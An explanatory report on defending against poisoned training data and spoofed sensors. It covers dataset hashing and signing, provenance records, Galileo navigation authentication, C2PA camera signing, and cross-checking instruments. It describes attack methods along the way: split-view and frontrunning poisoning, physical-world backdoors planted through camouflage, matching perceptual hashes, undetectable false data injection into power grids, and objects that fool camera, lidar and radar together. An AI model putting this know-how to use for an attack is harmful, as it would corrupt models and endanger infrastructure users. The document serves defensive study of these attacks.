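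An adversary could also plant a backdoor through the physical world. The committee wants the US Air Force to study opponents who use camouflage and concealment to influence a model's training without breaching any computers. For example, an army might paint an unusual marking on ordinary lorries for months, knowing that enemy drones were photographing them. If the enemy's analysts correctly labelled those pictures as harmless lorries, a model trained on them might learn to associate the marking with harmlessness, and the army could then paint it on missile launchers. This would work only if the enemy collected the right pictures and trained on them, which the army could not easily confirm.

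Ship tracking data can cause a similar problem even if nobody intends to poison a model. Software that learns normal shipping routes from AIS records of March 2026 would also learn from the straight lines near Hormuz. JMIC used AIS to count ships passing through the strait, and warned that satellite interference might make the counts inaccurate. Someone who later trains a trade forecasting model on those counts may never see the warning.

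In weather forecasting, the effects of false observations can persist even without retraining, because each new grid partly depends on a forecast from the previous one. The grids are also archived, and GenCast was trained on one such archive, ERA5, which holds past weather produced by assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues also took the grids for their attack from ERA5, but they tested only the effect on forecasts, not on training. A single episode of false observations would probably make little difference among decades of records, but a small error sustained for years might matter.

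Once somebody discovers tampering, the remedy is to remove the affected readings and retrain the model. In Colorado, investigators established when and how the gauges were tampered with, so a developer could leave out the damaged gauges for that year. This works only if the archive records which gauge produced each number. If it holds only regional averages, the developer has to discard the whole region's rainfall for the year or keep the false readings.

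## What can hashes, signatures and provenance records prove?

A record of which gauge produced each reading is useful only if nobody has altered it. Cryptography is very good at showing that a record is unaltered, but it cannot show that the gauge measured the river correctly.

### What each tool proves

SHA-256, the hash function that Carlini and colleagues recommend for datasets, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first, so if a picture's hash matches one recorded last year, the picture is bit for bit the same as it was then.

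Comparing a dataset's hash with the recorded one is useless if the recorded hash is false. When a website publishes a dataset and its hash on the same page, an intruder who replaces the dataset can replace the hash too. A digital signature lets users detect the swap. The maintainer computes the signature from the dataset's hash and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the replacement dataset.

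A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly this data, but that person may have stolen the key. Even if the maintainer signed it, the signature doesn't show that the maintainer examined the data first, and nobody who signs a list of 400 million pictures has looked at them all.

NSA and its partners recommend signature methods that future quantum computers could not break. This precaution makes sense even for a list of photographs, because datasets can stay in use for a long time. Developers were still downloading PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, 12 years after its release.

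A provenance record covers more of the data's history. For a photograph, it might give the web address, the download date, the name of the engineer who cropped it and the version used in training. NSA and its partners want organisations to keep such records in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones. An engineer who permanently resizes a picture would add the new version as a separate entry. Before each training run, the developer would check the database's certificate. If the check failed, the developer would stop the run and audit the whole database. The guidance allows some old material to be deleted, so "append-only" is more an aim than a strict rule.

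Each entry is still only a claim by the person who wrote it. If a contributor falsely states that a photograph shows Lisbon, the database will preserve the false statement unchanged. The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. Once somebody discovers that a website supplied poisoned pictures, the developer can use the record to find all of them in the training data, including cropped copies.

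Hashes, signatures and provenance records would not flag a misleading photograph that was already on a website when the dataset's maintainer first visited. The maintainer would hash the photograph, sign the list that contains it and correctly record where it came from.

### Checking a downloaded picture

Hashes work best against split-view poisoning. Suppose a dataset's maintainer downloads each picture when adding its address to the list, and publishes the picture's hash alongside the caption. If a new owner of the domain later replaces a picture, a developer's download tool computes the new picture's hash, finds that it differs from the published one and discards the picture. The new owner can still remove the original from the dataset, as would happen if the domain went offline.

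A hash can reveal that a picture has changed only if the maintainer hashed the picture itself. LAION-5B's maintainers at one point released a version with hashes of each picture's address and caption, but not of the picture. Those hashes would still have matched if a domain's new owner had replaced the picture, because the address and caption would have stayed the same.

A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. Carlini and colleagues report that the original picture files of LAION-400M no longer existed for comparison, only numerical summaries of their content. The hashes that now come with the dataset were presumably computed from a later download. If so, they can reveal pictures replaced after that download, but any picture replaced earlier was hashed as if it were the original.

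Strict hash checking discards many available pictures because websites often change them. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files, downloaded in 2018, and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have discarded 1.8 million available pictures and kept a third of the dataset.

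A developer who discarded the roughly 183 million changed pictures in LAION-400M would lose nearly half the dataset to stop an attack that might involve a thousand pictures.

The 183 million figure is less precise than the CC-3M result. Without the original files, the researchers couldn't compare hashes, so they compared the numerical summaries and counted a picture as changed if the similarity score fell below 0.99. This misses small changes that would alter a picture's hash, such as saving it at slightly lower quality. But the count was already 175 million in April 2022 and rose by only 8 million in the next four months, so some of the 175 million may reflect differences in how the pictures were processed rather than changes on the websites.

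Maintainers could reduce the loss by updating their hashes. NSA and its partners advise them to download their data again periodically, verify that any changed picture is clean, and remove or flag it if not. For LAION-400M, a person who spent one second on each of the 183 million pictures would need nearly six years without a break. Software could do much of this, but the protection would then depend on the software recognising poisoned pictures, which a hash check does not have to do.

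A maintainer could also distribute the pictures themselves, so users wouldn't need to fetch them from strangers' websites. YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr photographs and videos, does this, but the approach is seldom practical at web scale.

### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of what a picture looks like, so resizing or recompressing the picture barely changes the hash. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records which squares are lighter than average. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which would let a developer keep many of the pictures that a strict check rejects.

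This tolerance also helps an attacker. Many different pictures produce the same pattern of light and dark squares, so an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture little by little until its fingerprint matches the original's. This gradual approach doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, because even a small change to a picture produces a completely different fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attacks.

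They would still catch a careless replacement, such as the advertisement that a domain squatter served in place of every CC-3M picture on one site. A developer might reasonably use them to clean up a dataset, but not to protect it against a deliberate attack.

### Changing when a snapshot is taken

Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot does not protect against a false edit that someone made just before the copy, because the edit is part of the snapshot and the hash still matches. This attack, called frontrunning, depends on knowing when each article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies that make this knowledge less useful.

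Under the first, Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place for an unknown part of the day. If volunteers take an average time Δ to undo a false edit and the copying takes a total time *T*, the chance that the edit is still there when its article's turn comes is roughly

Δ ÷ *T*

For English Wikipedia, Δ was about 2.5 hours. With copying spread over 24 hours, about 10% of false edits would get into the snapshot.

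This looks worse than the 6.5% success rate that the researchers calculated for the existing system, but that figure is based on stricter assumptions. A better comparison is with the 32% of undone edits that stay up longer than the roughly one-hour uncertainty in an attacker's timing. On that basis, random order would cut the success rate from around a third to around a tenth without slowing the copying.

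The second remedy is to delay the release of the finished snapshot and apply the corrections that moderators make during the delay. Extending the review from five minutes to a day would reduce the share of bad edits that get through from 50% to 10%. The corrections would have to come only from trusted moderators, because otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete accurate text.

A day's delay hardly matters for a dataset that people will use for years. But an attacker can still target an article or a language edition with few moderators, or use many accounts to restore a false edit each time somebody removes it. Neither remedy helps if an edit looks correct to the volunteers, because they will leave it in place however long the review lasts.

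NSA and its partners endorsed both remedies in May 2025. They still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times.

### Data with no original version

The same guidance acknowledges that for general web crawls "there are no original curated views to which cryptographic hashes can be attached". A developer can hash a crawled page on arrival to detect later tampering in its own storage, but this won't detect tampering that happened earlier, while the page was on someone else's server.

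The NSA and its partners advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. Few developers of large language models are likely to follow this advice, because a web crawl is usually their largest source of text. Companies that adapt somebody else's model can't easily follow it either, because that model was probably trained on crawled data.

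The guidance suggests asking dataset and model providers to formally certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. This would give providers a reason to keep records and respond to warnings, but a provider that hadn't noticed a poisoned website could still sign the certificate honestly.

### Signed lists and bills of materials

Eight of the 13 datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now have cryptographic hashes of their pictures. Hashes don't stop a maintainer, or someone who has broken into the maintainer's account, from giving different lists to different developers, because each list could have matching hashes and a valid signature.

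Carlini and colleagues propose a public log to expose this, modelled on certificate transparency. That system records the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can notice if somebody has obtained a false one. A similar log for datasets would contain every address, caption and hash, and any developer could confirm that they had received the same list as everyone else. Outsiders could also use it to find wrong captions and expired domains that a developer working alone might miss.

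Software companies already use bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for datasets. A dataset's bill of materials can name its sources, licence, hashes and processing steps. If somebody finds a poisoned source, each company can search its lists to see which of its models are affected. A signature shows who issued the list, but not whether the issuer left out a source.

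Ordinary dataset records have often been incomplete. In 2023, a team led by Shayne Longpre audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for about 70% of them. Licences matter to lawyers as well as engineers, so these sites probably didn't record less prominent details, such as who removed the duplicates, any better. Moving incomplete records into a standard format will make them easier to search, but it won't supply the missing information.

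### Keys inside sensors

A sensor that signs its readings has to contain a private key, and an attacker may be able to steal the sensor and try to extract the key. Manufacturers can put the key in a secure chip that does the signing and is designed never to release the key. An attacker who copies the rest of the device's memory still can't sign readings on another machine.

The same chip can support attestation. As the device starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip signs the hashes. A flood forecaster's server compares them with the hashes of approved software and refuses data from any gauge whose hashes don't match. Without this check, an intruder who had rewritten a gauge's software could make it sign any reading.

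A successful check proves that the device started with the approved software. That software may have a flaw that an intruder could exploit after startup. The check also does not examine the device's physical surroundings, so the farmers in Colorado could still have covered an attested rain gauge.

### Authenticated satellite navigation

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has authenticated its public navigation messages since 24 July 2025 through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), it was the first such service on any satellite navigation system. Many existing receivers need only a software update to use it.

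Each Galileo satellite broadcasts data about its orbit and the time, followed by short codes computed from the data and a secret key. About half a minute later, it broadcasts the key, which the receiver uses to check the codes. Each key is the hash of the next one, so a receiver can hash a new key repeatedly until it reaches an earlier key that Galileo has signed. An attacker can't work out the next key, because that would mean reversing the hash.

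Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make valid codes for false data. The receiver must therefore reject data that arrives after the key for that data is published, so it needs its own clock, typically accurate to within 30 seconds. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that made four receivers, two of them commercial products, accept false positions as authenticated. The attacks combined false signals with manipulation of the receivers' clocks, and did not break the cryptography. A receiver that sets its clock over the internet needs to authenticate that connection too.

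Rebroadcast signals are a more basic problem. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* explains that a receiver needs each signal's contents and exact arrival time, and that OSNMA protects only the contents. If an attacker records the signals in one harbour and immediately retransmits them in another, the messages and codes are genuine, but a ship's receiver in the second harbour will calculate that it is in the first. An accurate enough clock may reveal the delay, but many receivers don't have one.

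The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) does not guarantee that a position calculated from authenticated data is authentic, because this also depends on the receiver, and the EU has no current plans to certify receivers. Unless a certified or otherwise approved system supplements it, the service is only for uses that cannot affect human safety, so a pilot cannot rely on OSNMA alone to protect against spoofing during an approach.

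Two further services should authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure their distance from each satellite:

| Galileo service | Authenticates the data | Authenticates the distance signal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Yes | No | Operational since July 2025 |
| Signal Authentication Service | Yes | Yes, for one encrypted signal | Internal tests began in December 2025; still to come in July 2026 |
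| Open Service Authentication | Yes | Yes | Planned for second-generation satellites |

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) describes the second service, in which the satellites encrypt one of their signals. Users will receive pieces of the code sequence over the internet, encrypted with OSNMA keys that Galileo will broadcast later. This should make it much harder to forge a signal with false timing. A complete recording of the genuine signal would still contain the right sequence, so receivers will probably need good clocks to detect a rebroadcast.

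In outdoor tests in Norway, ESA found that receivers with OSNMA could distinguish genuine navigation messages from altered ones. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. Romania requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels. The centre says that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing" and offers no protection against jamming.

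A tachograph records how long a driver has been working, so the driver, who has the best access to the receiver, may also have a reason to falsify its data. The driver could cover the antenna and feed recorded signals directly into the device. With OSNMA, the receiver needs only a moderately accurate clock to reject a recording from the day before.

Authentication also happens at intervals, while an autopilot uses positions continuously. GPS World's *Signal authentication is not navigation integrity* (2026) argues that receivers should report the time since the last successful check along with each position. It also recommends that systems withhold a position when the evidence is too weak, and prevent other software from silently reusing the last good one. Otherwise, a navigation program might keep treating a position as authenticated long after the checks began to fail.

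### Cameras that sign their pictures

The most widely supported provenance standard for pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A picture that follows the standard carries a Content Credential, a signed record of how it was made and edited. C2PA explains that the record contains hashes of the picture and the provenance data, so any later change to either breaks the match. Editing software that supports the standard can record a change and sign the new version. A website that resizes an upload without doing so will break the match or strip out the record.

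Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* verifies how a photograph was created, but not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". Sony's cameras can also check that the subject is three-dimensional, to stop people from passing off a photo of a screen as a real scene. A stop sign with misleading stickers would pass this check because it is a real three-dimensional object.

A camera can even sign a picture it did not take. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware, the software built into a camera, that added signing under the C2PA standard to its Z6 III. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from a camera without signing, and later an AI-generated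 picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera and its key were both genuine, and attestation would probably not have helped, because the flaw was in Nikon's official firmware.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped cameras from obtaining new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued and told photographers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid, so those who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof.

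Revoking the certificates also failed to stop the false pictures from passing. The checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked, but did not by default. When Horshack switched the lookup on, the pictures failed. heise's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the pictures. Nikon could not fix this alone, because other people maintain the tools. The enthusiast site Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled in August 2026, a year after the launch.

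C2PA now runs a conformance programme that requires products to pass a security evaluation before they can get a certificate from an approved authority. An earlier, interim list of trusted certificates has been frozen since 1 January 2026. Pictures signed while a certificate on that list was valid will still count as valid under the old rules after the certificate expires. Checking software therefore has to treat expired certificates differently from revoked ones, so its default settings matter even more.

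The Content Authenticity Initiative, which exists to promote the technology, reports a growing number of conforming products in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Sony charges an extra $24.99 a year for signing and supports it only for still pictures.

A developer who accepted only signed pictures from the web would lose most of the genuine ones, including nearly everything from before the C2PA standard existed. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can make people trust a picture less, even though C2PA isn't meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. A missing signature on an ordinary website is little reason to doubt a picture, but a picture agency that required its photographers to use signing cameras would have a much better reason to question an unsigned file.

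## Can comparison between independent sources expose false data?

When the Colorado farmers covered a rain gauge, a working gauge in the next field would still have recorded the rain, and comparing the two would have shown that one was wrong. An organisation can make this comparison without any authority over the gauges or their owners. It works only if the sources are independent, meaning that whatever falsifies one is unlikely to falsify the others.

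### Instruments that measure the same thing

Every instrument has a margin of error, so its reading is a range. Suppose four thermometers in one room give ranges of 19 to 21, 20 to 22, 20.5 to 21.5 and 30 to 31 degrees. No temperature lies in all four ranges, so at least one thermometer is wrong. If the operator assumes that only one is wrong, the true temperature must lie in at least three of the ranges, which leaves 20.5 to 21 degrees. The fourth thermometer's range lies entirely outside that interval, so that thermometer is the faulty one.

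*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives the general rule. If at most *f* of *n* instruments are wrong, the true value lies between the lowest and highest values that fall within at least *n* − *f* of the ranges they report. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof. Computers use a modified version of the method to set their clocks from several internet time servers.

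A faulty instrument can escape notice if its error is small. Suppose the true temperature is 20.8 degrees and the fourth thermometer gives a range of 19 to 20.6. The method now returns 20 to 21, which overlaps all four ranges, so the operator cannot tell which thermometer is wrong. An attacker who controls one thermometer can therefore make the result less precise, but cannot make it exclude the true value.

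The number of instruments an operator needs to keep the result reasonably narrow depends on how the instruments can fail. The table gives the number for each type of failure.

| How a faulty instrument behaves | To tolerate one faulty instrument | To tolerate two |
|---|---|---|
| It fails in a way the operator can detect | 2 | 3 |
| It gives a wrong range of normal width | 3 | 5 |
| It gives a wrong range of any width | 4 | 7 |

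An operator who expects attacks should use one of the last two rows, because an attacker will try to make the instrument appear to work. In a ten-sensor simulation, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well when no more than a third of the sensors were faulty.

The method cannot help if most of the instruments are wrong. Suppose three of five thermometers falsely give 30 to 31 degrees and the other two correctly give 20 to 21. An operator who assumes at most two faults accepts 30 to 31 and discards the two good thermometers. An operator who allows for three faults gets a range of 20 to 31, which contains the true temperature but is too wide to be much use.

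The result can also jump when a reading changes slightly. If the fourth thermometer in the original example gave 21.5 to 23 degrees, the method would return 20.5 to 21.5. Raising that thermometer's lower limit by a tenth of a degree would shrink the result to 20.5 to 21. Rushby generally prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the result.

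Readings taken at different times need wider ranges. Marzullo widens each range by the most the quantity could have changed since it was measured. If a river gauge is accurate to 5 centimetres and the river can rise or fall by 2 centimetres a minute, a ten-minute-old reading could be off by 25 centimetres either way. Comparing two such gauges at the same spot would still expose a false reading of 3.2 metres when the river was at 4.1, because their ranges would not overlap.

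Most river gauges, however, don't have a second gauge at the same spot. A gauge several kilometres upstream measures a different stretch of water, so the forecaster needs a rule that relates the two levels.

### Instruments connected by a known rule

Electricity grids use such rules on a large scale. A control centre receives readings from meters all over the grid and calculates a smaller set of quantities that determine the rest, which engineers call the state. In a simplified model of a grid, the readings follow

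*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the state and *e* is the meters' random error. *H* is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings the meters should show.

The control centre finds the state that best fits the readings and calculates what the meters would have shown if that state were correct. The differences between the actual and calculated readings form the residual. The centre squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root to get the residual's length. If the length exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

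Suppose three equally accurate meters measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. The true values are 10 and 4, so the meters read (10, 4, 6). An attacker changes the first reading to 13. No state fits (13, 4, 6) exactly, because 13 − 4 is 9. The best fit is *x*₁ = 12 and *x*₂ = 5, which would give readings of (12, 5, 7). The residual is (1, −1, −1), and its length is about 1.73. Its three entries are equal in size, so the test shows that a reading is bad but not which one.

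Whether 1.73 sets off an alarm depends on the size of the meters' errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of checks, the threshold is about 0.98 and the test detects the change. If the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is about 1.96 and the test misses it.

The attacker can avoid the alarm by also changing the third reading to 9. The readings (13, 4, 9) fit *x*₁ = 13 and *x*₂ = 4 exactly, so the residual is zero, although the estimate of *x*₁ is wrong by 3.

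*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), an extended version of a 2009 paper, proved that this works in general. The attacker chooses an error *c* for the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The estimated state shifts by *c*, so the readings calculated from it shift by *Hc*. The actual readings have shifted by the same amount, so the residual doesn't change. In the example, *c* is (3, 0) and *a* is (3, 0, 3). The test checks only whether the readings fit a possible state, and the altered readings fit a different possible state.

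Such an attack doesn't require control of most of the meters. With *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough for some undetectable attack, so any two are enough in the example. Far fewer may be enough in a large grid, because each quantity affects only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually insert a chosen error into one quantity by changing the readings of 10 meters.

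A real attack would be much harder than in the simulation. The attacker would need to know *H*, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes whenever engineers take equipment out of service. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might notice something wrong, and the simplified model is less accurate for large grids.

One defence is to protect enough meters to determine the state on their own. Any attack on the other meters will then change the residual. In the example, protecting the meters for *x*₁ and *x*₂ is sufficient, because any change to the third meter will conflict with them. An organisation can therefore protect a few well-placed sensors of its own with zero trust and physical security, and use them to check many outside sensors that it cannot protect this way.

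### Recovering the true state

An operator who has to keep the system running needs to know its true state as well as detect false readings. Secure state estimation is a group of methods for finding that state when some readings are false.

If the example has a fourth meter measuring *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the attacker again changes only the first reading, the meters read (13, 4, 6, 14). The operator leaves out each meter in turn and checks whether the other three are consistent. They are consistent only when the first meter is left out, so the operator can identify its reading as false and recover the true values, *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 4.

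If the attacker changes two readings, the same procedure gives the wrong answer. With readings of (13, 4, 9, 14), only the first three are consistent with one another, so the operator discards the correct fourth reading and accepts a false value of 13.

A system is observable if its sensors provide enough information to work out its state. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), exact recovery from an attack on any *k* sensors is possible, in the absence of random error, if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2*k* sensors. If removing some set of 2*k* sensors makes the system unobservable, two different states can produce identical readings on all the remaining sensors. The attacker can then make *k* sensors in that set match the false state while the other *k* still match the true one, and the operator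 cannot tell which *k* are false.

Therefore, no method can guarantee recovery once an attacker controls half of the sensors, as *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out. Even having twice as many honest sensors as false ones does not guarantee recovery if the honest ones don't measure the right things. In the three-meter example, no method could recover the true values after a single false reading, because one meter cannot determine two unknown quantities.

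Checking the condition can take a lot of computing because it involves every possible combination of sensors, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) notes. An engineer might have to check 184,756 combinations to find out whether a 20-sensor system could withstand an attack on any five sensors. Moving systems sometimes need fewer sensors because successive readings provide extra information. For example, a series of position readings also reveals a train's speed.

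### Challenging a sensor

The checks described so far use whatever readings arrive. An active challenge test instead makes a deliberate change and sees whether the sensor's readings respond as they should.

If a lidar or radar sensor skips a pulse at random, the genuine reflection disappears, but an attacker who doesn't expect the pause keeps sending false ones. Yasser Shoukry and four co-authors proposed a system of this kind, PyCRA, in 2015 and tested it on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed. The next year, Hocheol Shin and colleagues used a cheap microcontroller to bypass it on a medical device that counts drops of fluid. Their spoofer detected each pause and stopped transmitting before the sensor could pick up the false signal. The test therefore works only if the sensor can react faster than the attacker.

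A thermometer or an ordinary camera doesn't send out a signal that it could pause, but an operator who controls part of the physical process can change that instead. A dam operator could release a little extra water at a random time and check that a gauge downstream shows the rise. This would expose an attacker who was replaying yesterday's readings, but not one who knew about the release and adjusted the false readings to match. A weather forecaster can't make it rain to test a rain gauge. Pouring water into the gauge would show that the mechanism works, but somebody could cover it again afterwards.

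### Comparing satellite positions with measured motion

A vehicle can check its satellite position against its own movement. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so false satellite signals don't affect them. If the satellite positions indicate that a car has moved 30 metres east while its inertial and wheel sensors indicate that it has gone straight ahead, one of the two is wrong.

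Inertial sensors can reliably check satellite positions only over short periods because their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the calculated position off by 18 metres after a minute and by 1,800 metres after ten minutes. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can avoid detection because the discrepancy looks like this drift. Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct the drift. If those positions are false, the correction makes the inertial position false as well, and the two will agree.

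Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, designed a detector for slow spoofing of self-driving cars. At each step, it compares the car's movement according to satellite positions with its movement according to onboard sensors, and divides the difference by the normal uncertainty. It then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, *ρ* × old total + excess)

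The excess is the disagreement minus the sum of its normal level and a tolerance, so it is negative when the disagreement is small. The number *ρ*, which is at most 1, sets how slowly old evidence fades. With *ρ* = 1, an excess of 0.2 at every step adds up to 12 after 60 steps. If a single glitch adds 5 to a total of zero and each later step adds −1, the total returns to zero after five of those steps. A neural network combines the total with other measures of the disagreement to estimate the probability of spoofing, and the detector raises an alarm only if that probability stays high for several steps in a row.

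On one dataset, the detector achieved an AUROC of 0.9932, meaning that a randomly chosen moment of spoofing had a 99.32% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal moment. That is a very good result, but an operator can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect in a year of driving, when nearly every moment is normal. Sabir and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot manipulate the onboard sensors, and their study excludes attacks on both sources. Trippel's team showed that sound can falsify the readings of some accelerometers, though an attacker would have to do this to a moving car while also spoofing its satellite signals.

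### Deceiving several sensors together

Self-driving cars usually combine data from cameras, lidar and often radar, a technique called sensor fusion. Many engineers have regarded fusion as a defence against spoofing because they assume nobody can attack every sensor at once. If at least one sensor is unaffected, a good enough algorithm could in principle rely on it.

Combining data from several sensors is different from checking whether they agree. Some systems identify objects separately with each sensor and then compare the results. Others merge the data first and identify objects afterwards, so they may never detect that the sensors disagreed. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used only the camera to attack models that fuse camera and lidar data, even though the camera is generally considered the less important of the two.

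An attacker can also deceive all the sensors with one object. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to shape an ordinary-looking object, such as a slightly damaged traffic cone, so that neither the camera's software nor the lidar's recognises it as an obstacle. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded driving scenes. A real lidar missed a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames, and both sensors missed it at 85% to 90% of the positions tested in a miniature setup. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

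The most convincing demonstration on a real car also included radar. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) drove a test car towards another car while drones held two small panels, about a quarter of a square metre in total, near the second car. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the second car.

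| Sensor | Without the panels | With the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues counted the car as detected if any one of the three sensors found it, a rule that favoured the defender. Even so, the combined system found it in only about 10% of frames, and never from more than 15 metres away. When the researchers fed these results into Apollo's planning software, the planned path led to a collision. Disguising the panels as advertising on the car ahead worked about as well as using drones.

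The attacker in this experiment had large advantages, including full knowledge of the detection system, a choice of road, and a test car that drove at no more than 20 miles per hour. The result still undermines the idea that sensors are independent because they use different technology. Lidar, cameras and radar use different kinds of waves, but all three sense the same stretch of road, so something placed there can affect them all.

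More recently, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) tried to make sensors agree on false objects by inserting them into both the camera pictures and the lidar data of 400 recorded street scenes. The software detected 342 of the objects (85.5%), including 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians. This is weaker evidence than the drone test because the researchers altered the recordings directly instead of deceiving physical sensors. The false objects also came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so it is unsurprising that the software accepted most of them. A real attacker would have to project both illusions onto the same spot, within tens of milliseconds of each other, while the target was moving.

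Defences have not kept up with this work. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. They also found a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree with each other. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a similar check, which compares the radio messages that cars send each other with what a car's own sensors detect. It acknowledges that an attacker who falsifies both could pass the check. It suggests attestation, which would not expose a deceptive object on the road, and sensors with "independent attack surfaces".

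To judge whether two sources are independent, an operator can ask what a single attacker would have to do to falsify both. A second satellite receiver on the same ship adds almost no protection, because one spoofer can deceive both receivers. A satellite receiver and a depth sounder are a better pair, because to keep them consistent, a spoofer would have to choose a false route with the same water depths as the real one or interfere with the sounder as well. Sensors of the same model can also share a software flaw, and one intruder can send false data to all the sensors on a network.

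### Agreement between websites

No law of physics connects the pages in a web crawl, but a developer can still check whether different websites agree. NSA and its partners suggest that a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. The developer would then not have to decide which domains to trust.

Comparing independent sources is appealing because an attacker is much less likely to control several of them than one. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any particular website. If a picture appears on three sites and the chances are independent, the chance that the attacker controls all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

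If one company owns all three sites, an attacker who breaks into the company's account controls all of them, and the chance is back to 1%. The same is true if two of the sites automatically copy from the third. The table shows the average chance when only some groups of three have a common owner or source and the rest are fully independent.

| Share of groups with a common owner or source | Chance that the attacker controls all three sites |
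|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if only one group in a hundred has a common owner or source, the risk is about a hundred times higher than the simple calculation gives. Copying is also common on the web. Newspapers print the same agency photograph with the same caption, shops reuse the manufacturer's product pictures, and many sites republish Wikipedia articles. If the original caption is wrong, hundreds of sites may repeat the error even without an attack.

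A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the three sites as a random sample. An attacker can register three new domains and publish the same false picture and caption on all of them, which gives the attacker control of all three sites with certainty for the price of the domain names. The Pravda network already publishes the same material on many websites. Simon Weckert deceived Google Maps in a similar way with a handcart of 99 phones.

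Comparing websites is therefore much better for protecting existing pictures than for vetting new ones. If a picture has been on three unrelated sites for years and a stranger buys one of the domains and replaces it, the new picture won't match the other two copies. The developer can then reject it, even if the maintainer never recorded a hash. If a picture first appeared last month on three little-known sites, the number of sites is only weak evidence that it is genuine.

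A developer could try to count independent owners instead of websites. Domain registrations, shared servers and shared advertising accounts can reveal that two sites have the same owner, and publication dates can show which site copied from which. But registration records often hide the owner's name, and a careful attacker will use separate accounts. The developer also has to judge which sites look independent enough, though the method was supposed to avoid a similar judgement about which domains to trust. Voting between models trained on different parts of the data can fail in a similar way if one attacker gets false examples into most of the parts.

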